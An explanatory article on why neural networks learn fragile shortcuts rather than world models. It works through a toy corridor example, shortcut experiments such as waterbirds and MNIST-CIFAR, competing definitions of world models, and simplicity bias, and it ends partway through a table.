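# When neural networks rely on fragile heuristics instead of representing their environment, and how to tell

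## Two ways to predict the same data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Neural networks label photographs, continue text, choose moves in board games and forecast the paths of planets, often with very few errors. But a low error rate doesn't show how a network produces its outputs. The network may work out the facts that determine the right answer, such as where every disc lies on a board, or it may rely on cues and rules of thumb that gave right answers throughout the examples but fail when circumstances change. Both kinds of network can get identical scores on their training data. Researchers therefore study why training so often produces the second, fragile kind, and what evidence would show which kind a given network is.

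### Networks, losses and training data

A network transforms its input in stages, or layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, and the numbers between the input and output are called activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, write the network as a function f and split it at some layer, so that f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). The function f₁ turns the input x into activations, and f₂ turns the activations into the output. This split is useful because an experimenter can read or overwrite the activations without changing the rest of the network.

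The loss measures how bad a network's output is. In gradient descent, the computer works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss over a batch of examples. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Much of the work on small artificial worlds trains networks by next-token prediction, where the data are sequences of tokens, such as word fragments in a text or moves in a game. The network receives the tokens so far and gives a probability to each possible next one. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 1/2, 1.10 for a probability of 1/3, and 0 for a probability of 1.

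Unless the designers add a penalty on the weights, the training loss depends only on the network's outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training example therefore have the same loss, however differently they compute those outputs, and nothing in the data pushes gradient descent from one towards the other.

The process that supplies a network's training examples makes some inputs common, some rare and some impossible. This pattern is the training distribution. The usual check on a finished network uses fresh examples from the same distribution, which catches a network that has only memorised its training set but misses many other problems. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the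 moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, size or location would therefore work on the training pictures and on any fresh pictures made in the same way. The network had learned to use location. This became clear only under a distribution shift, a change in how the inputs arise. When the shapes appeared in other places, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

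### A walker in a corridor

We can work out everything by hand in a smaller world. A walker stands in a corridor with five positions, numbered 1 to 5, and starts at 1. Each move is L (one position down), R (one position up) or "stay". The corridor has a wall at each end, so L is illegal at 1 and R is illegal at 5. The network receives the list of moves so far and has to predict the next one.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained several kinds of network on this world, which they call a lattice. They generated each walk by choosing among the legal moves with equal probability at every step. The best possible prediction therefore assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two legal moves at a wall and 1/3 to each of the three moves elsewhere.

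To predict that well at every step, a network needs to track one fact, the walker's position. This position is the corridor's state. An environment's state is the set of facts that determine, under its rules, what can happen next. Once the state is known, the history that led to it has no bearing on what can follow. For example, the walks "R, R, L" and "stay, stay, R" both end at 2, so the same continuations are possible after either walk.

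One solution, the position tracker, computes

position = 1 + (number of Rs) − (number of Ls)

over the entire walk. This is always correct, because the data contain only legal moves. (In the otherwise similar "gridworld" of Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, the walker can push against a wall and go nowhere, and plain counting would break down.)

The other solution, the window counter, computes the same sum over only the last ten moves. It treats L as illegal when that sum is 1 or less, and R as illegal when it is 5 or more.

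On a walk of up to ten moves, the last ten moves are the whole walk, so both solutions add up the same numbers, give the same probabilities and incur the same loss. If every training walk is that short, adding more of them does not help separate the two solutions. Longer walks would help, but only against windows shorter than the walk. Vafa and colleagues used walks of 100 moves, which would quickly penalise a window of ten but not a window of 100.

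The solutions first differ at the eleventh move. After R followed by ten stays, the walker is at 2 and may go left. But the R has just dropped out of the window, which now holds only the ten stays, so the window counter computes a position of 1 and rules out L.

| Walk | True position | Window count | Legal moves | Moves the window counter allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, R, stay, L | 2 | 2 | L, stay, R | L, stay, R |
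| stay, R, then nine stays | 2 | 2 | L, stay, R | L, stay, R |
| R, then ten stays | 2 | 1 | L, stay, R | stay, R |
| R, R, R, R, then ten stays | 5 | 1 | L, stay | stay, R |

The window count leaves out every move before the last ten, so it is too low by the walker's position ten moves ago, minus 1. It is correct only if the walker stood at 1 ten moves ago. On long random walks, the walker spends 2/13 of its time there, so the count is correct about 15% of the time.

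But a wrong count doesn't always produce a wrong prediction. When its count is one too low, the window counter still allows the correct moves if the walker is at 1, 3 or 4, and is wrong only at 2 and 5. Someone who tested a few eleven-move walks could easily miss the fault.

### A test that "stay" can pass

A common way to check whether a network has learned the rules of a world is to see whether its most probable next move is legal. This check is nearly useless in the corridor, because "stay" is legal everywhere. A network that always ranked "stay" first would pass every time without computing anything about the walker's position.

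Training could plausibly produce such a network, too. Over long random walks, "stay" makes up 5/13 of all moves and L and R make up 4/13 each, so a network that learned only these frequencies would rank "stay" as the most likely move at every step. Its loss would distinguish it from the position tracker, averaging about 1.09 per move against 0.97, but both would score 100% on the legality check. All the networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on the five-position corridor also scored 100% on this check, so that score alone is almost no evidence of what they had learned.

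Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show the same weakness in a version of Connect-4 where players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 can pick an invalid move only when some column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, it picks a valid move in more than 99% of board states.

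### Do real networks split like this?

A network's reliance on fragile heuristics can show up when sequence length changes. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on many small worlds of the corridor type. Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, process all the tokens of a sequence in parallel. The networks did very well at the lengths they had trained on and poorly at other lengths. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that transformers learn to track a state more or less separately for each length, so training at one length helps little at another and sometimes hurts. Recurrent networks, which update a running summary one token at a time, applied what they had learned at one length to others.

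In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of numbers, mostly lists of sixteen. The networks saw the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All of them reached 100% training accuracy. The researchers then removed the second of each network's two attention layers, which move information between tokens. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to almost zero, with hardly any in between.

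So the same data led to two different algorithms. The networks that used both attention layers also sorted longer lists almost perfectly, but the networks that used only one did not. Even at short lengths, the one-layer solution failed on lists of consecutive integers, such as 41 to 56 in shuffled order. Random training lists almost never look like that, so the failure barely increased the training loss.

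### Birds and backgrounds

A feature is any property of the input that a network could compute and use. A causal feature determines the right answer through the environment's own rules, so it still does so when the data changes. Papers also call it a "core" or "signal" feature. A proxy, usually called a "shortcut" or "spurious feature", correlates with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. In the corridor, the sum over the whole walk is a causal feature and the sum over the last ten moves is a proxy. The window counter is a heuristic, meaning a rule inside the network that gives the right output in many cases but does not follow from the full state.

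The standard example of a proxy is the background in a set of doctored bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They trained a network to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The correct label depended only on the bird, but 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so a network that used only the background would be right 95% of the time. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

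After ordinary training, the network classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted as in the training set, but its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%, a weakness that could not be seen from its results on the training images.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, repeated the experiment and also tried leaving out every mismatched bird. With the mismatched birds in the training set, ordinary training gave 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% on the worst combination. Without them, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst combination, which is worse than chance. The network still made some use of the birds, since a network that used only the background would get every mismatched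 bird wrong. Real networks often mix a causal feature with a proxy in this way, so the corridor's clean choice between two solutions is somewhat idealised. Networks favour the background largely because textures like that of open water are simpler to learn than the shape of a beak.

### Telling the two apart

Researchers use three main kinds of test. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the walker's position, from a network's activations. In a causal intervention, researchers change the activations and observe how the output changes. In a distribution-shift test, they run the network on inputs drawn differently from the training data, ideally ones where the proxy and the state disagree, such as a gull in a bamboo forest or R followed by ten stays.

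Each can mislead. On walks of ten moves or fewer, the window counter and the position tracker compute the same number, so a probe would read the correct position equally well from either. A probe can also succeed on activations that have no effect on the output, which is why *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to suggest hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

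It is also easy to conclude too much from a failed shift test. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, found that their performance broke down when detours forced them off course, and concluded that the networks were far from having recovered the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of one of these networks and found an accurate map, which the network used to choose its turns. On unusual routes, the signal for the current position weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it.

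Like the window counter, this network relies on a window, but its window covers its own record of recent positions. When the experimenters erased that record, the current position became harder to read from the activations. Erasing the past moves did not have this effect. A window over positions can be short without losing information, because each position already sums up every move before it.

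## What counts as a faithful representation of the environment

The dispute over the Manhattan network is partly about definitions. Vafa and colleagues judged the network by the routes it would generate, while Beckmann and colleagues looked at what its activations contained and how the network used them. A network can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Both groups called what they were looking for a "world model", but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous. Three definitions are exact enough to apply to the corridor by hand. They concern a network's activations, its outputs, and how its internal codes change when something happens in the world.

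### Reading the state from the activations

Li and colleagues start with a world and an observation function α, which turns the world into the network's input. In the corridor, the world is the walker and everything it has done so far, and α writes down the moves. As before, f₁ turns the input into activations and f₂ turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a world model if there is a simplified picture of the world, M, that we can reach by two routes with the same result:

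φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every condition w of the world.

The function φ maps the world directly to the picture M, and g computes M from the activations. If M is the walker's position, φ returns that position from the state of the world, and g is a probe.

Without restrictions on g and φ, every network would pass, because we could pick any g and let M be whatever it outputs. Both functions must therefore come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Often g must be linear (a weighted sum of activations plus a constant), and φ must be something a person could describe.

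Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial world models. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read M from the raw input. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so a linear map of the world inside a language model may not count as learned. A world model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function can read M from the output.

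The "learned" condition is strict enough to exclude the world model of the corridor's position tracker, even though the tracker is right on every walk. Its formula is a weighted sum of the input, so a linear probe could read the position directly from the input, without a network. In the gridworld of Liu and colleagues, a push against a wall has no effect, so no weighted sum of the moves gives the position. A network whose activations gave the position linearly would therefore have computed something that a linear probe on the input could not. The corridor position does pass the "emergent" condition, because the correct prediction is the same at 2, 3 and 4 and so isn't enough to determine where the walker is.

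The activations might contain M without f₂ using it. Li and colleagues call a world model "causal" if M determines some varying aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if M determines the whole output. The position tracker's world model is causally complete. A well-known world model that is causal but not causally complete comes from a network trained to continue Amazon reviews one character at a time. Researchers found a single activation that tracked the reviewer's mood. Fixing it at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made it write negative text, but the mood alone did not determine the next character.

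Finally, a "local" world model holds only in part of the world. The window counter's model, for example, holds only on walks of up to ten moves.

Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately, so a network may combine a world model with assorted heuristics. Li and colleagues point out that a probe that does much better than chance but makes mistakes is compatible with such a combination. The world model would then explain only part of the network's behaviour.

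### Allowing exactly the possible continuations

The definition that Vafa and colleagues use ignores activations altogether. It applies to worlds that are deterministic finite automata. Such a world has a finite list of states and a rule that gives, for each state and token, either the next state or the verdict that the token is invalid. The corridor is an automaton with five states and three tokens. A network recovers the automaton if, after every valid history,

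continuations the network can generate = continuations valid from the current state.

The network has to give some probability to every legal continuation, of any length, and none to any illegal one. The sizes of the probabilities don't matter, so a network that gave "stay" 90% at every step could still recover the corridor. In practice, networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which a token counts as ruled out.

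We can check single next tokens instead of infinitely many continuations. Suppose that after every valid history the network allows exactly the valid next tokens. It allows a longer continuation only if it allows each token in turn. In a valid continuation, every token is a valid next token after a valid history, so the network allows them all. An invalid continuation has a first invalid token, which follows a valid history, so the network rules it out. Conversely, a single token is a continuation of length one, so a network that recovers the automaton also gets every next token right.

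The argument fails if the network is only nearly right. The Connect-4 program that ignores the board does so well because different boards can allow the same moves for a great many turns. If the columns are 1,000 discs high and each holds fewer than k discs, every move remains legal for the next 1,000 − k turns, however the discs are arranged. A one-step test can reveal a mistake about the arrangement only once a column is full, and few states have a full column.

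The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other. That continuation may be long. Positions 2 and 3 of the corridor allow the same three next moves, so no single move separates them, but the two-move continuation "L, L" does because it is legal from 3 and illegal from 2. Vafa and colleagues therefore built scores that compare longer continuations.

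The position tracker recovers the corridor. The window counter doesn't, since after R and ten stays it rules out a legal L.

### Codes that change as the state changes

Neither of these definitions deals with how a network's internal picture should change when something happens. That is the concern of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They study networks that turn observations into an internal code and have a separate part that predicts the next code from the current code and an action. Write r(s) for the code in state s, F(s, a) for the state that really follows when action a is taken in s, and F̂ for the network's own prediction rule. The network is faithful if

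F̂(r(s), a) = r(F(s, a)) for every state s and action a,

and if different states always have different codes.

The equation means that encoding and then predicting gives the same result as acting and then encoding. Suppose a network codes each position as ten times its number, and the walker is at 2 with R as its next move. Acting takes the walker to 3, which is encoded as 30. Encoding first gives 20, and a correct prediction rule adds 10 for the move R, which also gives 30. The network can use any code, as long as the prediction rule fits it.

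The equation would be too weak without the requirement for different codes. A network that coded every position as 0 and always predicted 0 would satisfy the equation but carry no information. This is a practical problem because many such networks learn by reducing the gap between the predicted code and the next actual code, and a constant code reduces that gap to zero. Designers add other training signals to prevent constant codes.

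The window counter fails before we apply the equation, because it doesn't have a single code for each position. The sequences "R, stay" and "R, then ten stays" both leave the walker at position 2, but the counter gives 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

### Where the definitions disagree

All three definitions favour the position tracker over the window counter on long walks. They come apart on less tidy networks.

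| Network | Li and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues | Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks only whether the position is odd or even | World model of odd and even | Fails | Fails |
| Tracks the position correctly but computes its output from the last ten moves | World model, but not a causal one | Fails | Passes |
| Uses a separate correct rule for each length of walk | Passes | Passes | Passes if each position always gets the same code |
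| Window counter that never receives more than ten moves | Local world model | Fails | Passes |

An abstraction can be correct but coarse. For example, a network could track only whether the position is odd or even, which follows an exact rule: L and R switch it, and "stay" leaves it unchanged. This network satisfies the equation of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, but it gives positions 1, 3 and 5 the same code. They acknowledge that related frameworks accept abstractions that lose information, but they insist on distinct codes so that the same network can serve any task defined on the state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* is less strict and says that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

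Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify what the network has to predict. If the corridor's floor tiles alternate between black and white and the task is to predict their colours, then whether the position is odd or even determines which colours can follow, so that is the state. It isn't enough for predicting legal moves, because positions 1, 3 and 5 are all odd but only 1 and 5 have walls.

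**A network can encode a state without using it.** Li and colleagues describe activations with two parts, where one part contains a world model and f₂ reads only the other. A probe would find the position on walks of any length, but the network would still rule out legal moves. Only the "causal" condition excludes this case. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's definition doesn't mention the final output, and they found experimentally that networks can also do well at a task even when their internal predictions are inaccurate.

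The extreme case of a correct state that comes from crude rules is a table that lists the resulting tic-tac-toe board for every possible sequence of moves. The table is never wrong, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to call it a model of the game. Their basic definition doesn't clearly exclude it, though, because if the table has one activation for each sequence, a linear probe with one weight per sequence can read any quantity from it. They recommend a control that would probably expose this, which is to replace f₁ with a random function that outputs equally many numbers and test whether a probe does just as well.

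A patchwork, such as a hundred separate rules for walks of 1 to 100 moves, falls between the table and a single counting rule. On those walks, a correct patchwork can satisfy all three definitions. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats the difference as one of degree. On this account, a system captures a real pattern to the extent that it compresses the data, rather than listing them, and predicts reliably better than chance. The counting rule compresses the data a great deal, while the table doesn't compress them at all. Freeborn calls competence spread over locally reliable fragments "fractured understanding". The difference matters for a walk of 101 moves, because the counting rule still works but the patchwork has no rule for that length.

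The window counter never makes a mistake on walks of ten moves or fewer. It fails the definition of Vafa and colleagues only because that definition covers histories of every length. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's conditions cover states and actions, and every position and legal move can come up within ten moves. Calling the window count a proxy is a claim about longer walks, and someone who will never see a longer walk may reasonably not care.

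These cases suggest a working definition of a world representation as internal activity that encodes the environment's state, changes as that state changes, and helps produce the network's output, over a stated range of inputs. It can leave out facts that don't affect what the network has to predict. Crude rules can produce it, but they are a reason to expect it to hold over a narrower range.

### Must a competent agent model its environment?

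We could avoid much of this trouble if good performance guaranteed a model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the good regulator theorem of 1970, often read as such a guarantee, shows only that a controller must respond to each state in a fixed way. A controller that always takes the same action also meets that requirement.

They prove a stronger theorem about agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of the transition probabilities: for each state s, action a and possible next state s′, the probability P that a leads from s to s′. The premises are these:

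1. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always observes the full state.
2. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, so that achieving any one of them is enough.
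3. Given a goal and the history so far, the agent picks one action, without randomness.
4. For every goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

It follows that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose that moves in the corridor can fail, and that R at position 2 takes the walker to 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it at 2. An experimenter who doesn't know the 0.7 gives the agent the goal of trying R at position 2 ten times and either succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two alternatives. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is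 62%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and switches at k = 7. The experimenter can work out from the switch that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong k, but only where the chances of the two alternatives are fairly close. The experimenter then repeats the procedure for every other transition.

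For a transition with probability 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.007 at depth 10,000. Even with δ = 0.9, it is at most about 0.02 at depth 10,000, so an agent that performs far worse than the best possible agent can still contain accurate probabilities, as long as its shortfall is no larger on very deep goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, at depth 100 and δ = 0.1, the error can be up to about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

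### Imperfect agents

Premise 4 is demanding because if an agent fails completely at even one goal, δ is 1 and the bound places no limit on the error of the recovered probabilities. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a version that requires only good average performance and allows the agent to choose at random. The proof depends on how much success an agent loses by choosing the less likely alternative. If the alternatives have chances of 75% and 25%, an agent that always picks the less likely one loses two thirds of its achievable success, so an agent that does well on average can't do this often. If the chances are 51% and 49%, always picking the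 less likely one loses only 4%, so we can't infer much from good performance about which one the agent picks.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also covers agents that randomise, but still requires competence at every goal. The result also requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would achieve at least half of the best possible chance, and its tosses would contain no information about the environment.

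### Narrow tasks and hidden states

The theorem gives no such guarantee for narrow tasks. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step, yet reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for maximising a single reward contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is here the number of states and m the number of actions. With five states and two actions, that is five bits, just enough to record the better action in each state. Five bits can't specify the transition probabilities, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

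*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) argues that agents able to carry out intentions shared by many tasks must encode a partial predictive model. Nayebi points out that, in general, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never require it to tell apart.

Hidden states raise another difficulty. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything, and Cifuentes shows that the result holds without this assumption, even if all states look identical to the agent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals in the proof still refer to the hidden states. The agent may therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After its first action it can act at random, because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if slowness were penalized. If goals referred only to what the agent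 observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal whatever the transition probabilities were.

Nayebi works with predictions about observations, so the conclusion is weaker. Different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations, so we can't infer the hidden probabilities from good performance. But an agent that performs well must distinguish in its memory between histories that lead to clearly different chances of future observations, provided the tasks test that difference.

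Cifuentes's analysis also weakens the original theorem as evidence about skilful behaviour. The bets in the proof require a comparison of two chances, not clever navigation, and both chances depend on the probability the experimenter wants to know. It is therefore not very surprising that an agent that reliably wins these bets contains that probability.

The theorem also does not establish a world representation in the sense above. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it shows the information is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table with an action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's premises.

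Even a perfect agent of this kind could depend on a proxy. Suppose a machine's state includes its temperature and a warning light that comes on whenever the machine overheats. The transition probabilities describe how the two change together, but they can be the same whether the heat turns on the light or the light causes the heat. An agent can therefore achieve every goal in this environment without representing which causes which, as long as nobody disconnects the light. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned the causal relations.

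## Why simple and easily extracted features win

The right rule and the wrong one both fit the corridor's data on walks of ten moves or fewer. The bird photographs were enough to distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, yet the network still relied heavily on the background. Something in training must therefore favour some solutions over others. Researchers call this simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on simple functions of the input when complex ones would fit as well or better. How much this explains depends on which of several senses of "simple" is meant, since a function can be simple in one sense and complex in another.

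### What "simple" means

Suppose the corridor has 1,000 positions and its floor tiles alternate between black and white. A network could use the walker's position to compute whether the walker is in the upper half of the corridor, or whether the tile underfoot is black.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) treats a feature as simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is the upper half of the corridor, and 999 if it is the tile colour.

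A function's frequency is how rapidly its output changes as its input changes. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) describes earlier work which found that networks are biased towards low-frequency functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures a closely related property, the total rise and fall of a network's output along straight lines between training inputs. The tile colour is complex by this measure too, because it changes at every step.

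Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a function. The questions "Is the position even?" and "Is the position above 500?" have about the same description length.

How easily a network can extract a feature depends on the form of the input as well as on the function. A network can easily get the tile colour from a photograph in which the tile fills most of the frame, but getting it from a list of moves is harder.

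Even description length, which seems the most objective of these measures, depends on the encoding, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. For any function with a short description, we can choose another encoding that makes the description long. The claim that networks prefer simple functions therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how to measure simplicity.

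### One simple feature among many complex ones

Shah and colleagues tested how strong the bias toward simple features is when many features each give the right label. Each example in their main synthetic dataset was a list of 50 numbers with a positive or negative label. The first number was between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single cut at zero separated them. In each of the other 49 numbers, the two labels occupied five alternating bands, and separating them took four cuts. The researchers then rotated the data at random, so that each input to the network mixed all the features.

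Any one of the 50 features was enough for 100% accuracy. To find out which ones a trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomised features in the test data, giving each example a value drawn without regard to its label. They scored the outputs by AUC (area under the curve), which is 1.0 if the outputs separate positive from negative examples perfectly and 0.5 if they do no better than guessing.

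Randomising the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while randomising all the complex features at once left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the networks' confidence. The result was the same with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples used the complex features and reached 100% accuracy. The original networks were therefore large enough, and had enough data, to learn the complex features.

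The same thing happened with images. Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten digit (from MNIST) to a small colour photograph (from CIFAR-10). One class combines zeros with cars, and the other combines ones with trucks. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images. Randomising the digits destroyed the networks' performance, while randomising the photographs had no effect. Yet one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

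In these experiments the simple feature was at least as predictive as the complex ones, so relying on it did not reduce accuracy on similar data. Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less predictive by moving 10% of its values into a middle zone where they carried no information about the label. This limited the feature to 95% accuracy, while the complex features, now with seven bands each, still allowed 100%. The networks continued to rely on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the uninformative cases. After that memorisation, little loss remains to push a network towards the complex features.

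Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer between input and output. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended it to a much wider class of datasets, whose features are statistically independent once the label is known. If a single threshold on one feature separates the labels by a wide enough margin, the trained network uses only that feature, however many complex ones there are. The proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that training converges. In experiments, they also found that networks trained on the bird photographs depended on only a few directions in the input.

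Later work has weakened the claim that networks ignore complex features completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the MNIST-CIFAR task and treats the largest components in a spectral analysis as a network's most important features. By this measure, networks generally do use the CIFAR photographs.

Teney and colleagues changed the networks' activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input. The most common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. On a ten-class version of the task, ReLU networks relied entirely on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. Teney and colleagues then used an automated search to find an activation function that favoured the photographs. Networks with this function relied more on the photographs at first,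 but drifted back to the digits with long enough training. The bias therefore depends partly on the network's design, though this change did not remove it.

### Predictivity and availability

Nobody can count the cuts needed to separate photographs of waterbirds from photographs of landbirds. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses two quantities that apply more widely. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

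To vary predictivity and availability independently, the researchers generated examples from two hidden numbers, a proxy and a core feature. Each number has a spread of 1 and is centred on +μ for positive examples and −μ for negative ones. Its predictivity is the probability that its sign gives the right label, so a larger μ means higher predictivity. To turn the two numbers into a list of 100 inputs, the researchers multiplied each by its own fixed random pattern and by an amplification factor a, then added the results. Doubling a feature's a doubles its contribution to the inputs but leaves its predictivity unchanged. They could also make a feature less available by passing it through random layers, which a network would have to undo.

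Both features carry information, so even the best possible classifier uses the proxy to some extent. Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on the proxy than that classifier did. They fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. When the proxy was equally predictive but more amplified, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did. With enough amplification, they preferred the proxy even when it was less predictive, for instance at a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks with linear activation functions, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, had a relatively small one.

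A feature's scale matters because gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. An amplified feature therefore gains influence sooner, even though a network could compensate for a small input with a large weight.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with two layers, using a standard approximation called the neural tangent kernel. They calculated how sensitive a trained network's predictions are to the scale of each feature. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network, the predictions are more sensitive to the proxy whenever

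a(proxy) × μ(proxy) > a(core) × μ(core).

If the features are equally predictive, the more amplified one always wins. Otherwise, the less predictive feature needs enough extra amplification to make up for its lower μ. A core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 has a μ of 1.28, and a proxy with a predictivity of 0.85 has a μ of 1.04, so the proxy wins once its amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's. A proxy with a predictivity of 0.6 has a μ of 0.25 and needs about five times the core feature's amplification. These thresholds are rough, because the derivation assumes very little spread within each class and replaces the ReLU formula with a simpler curve. Its main conclusions, that linear networks are largely unbiased and that availability can outweigh predictivity, agree with the experiments.

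In images, enlarging a feature acts like amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. An image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the label less well. This may explain why backgrounds are common proxies, since they usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

On the bird photographs, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, so Hermann and colleagues concluded that the background was more available than the bird. That inference alone would be circular, because it infers availability from the same excess reliance that availability is meant to explain. Better evidence comes from their next experiment, in which enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong setting.

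### Paying for a rule in bits

Availability helps explain why a network might use a proxy, but not how much data it would take to change that. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of how much data is needed by treating learning as a problem of sending a message. A sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a model that predicts labels from inputs, then uses it to encode the labels. A label to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the result of a coin toss, with probability 1/2, takes one bit. This is the usual loss, measured in bits.

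Some labels are unpredictable even for the best possible model. Every model has to pay for that uncertainty, so only the bits above this minimum affect the choice between models:

total cost = bits for the model + N × excess bits per label,

where N is the number of training examples. The hypothesis is that a network trained on N examples ends up using the features of whichever model has the lowest total. Gradient descent does not calculate this sum, so whether networks behave as if it did is a question for experiment.

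Suppose a proxy model takes 100 bits to describe and 0.30 excess bits to encode each label. A causal model takes 1,000 bits and 0.05 excess bits per label, and an environment-specific model takes 10,000 bits and has no excess. The environment-specific model uses clues to where each example came from, such as a camera's watermark, and applies whatever proxy works there. It predicts the training labels best, but it may fail in a new place.

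| Training examples | Proxy model | Causal model | Environment-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
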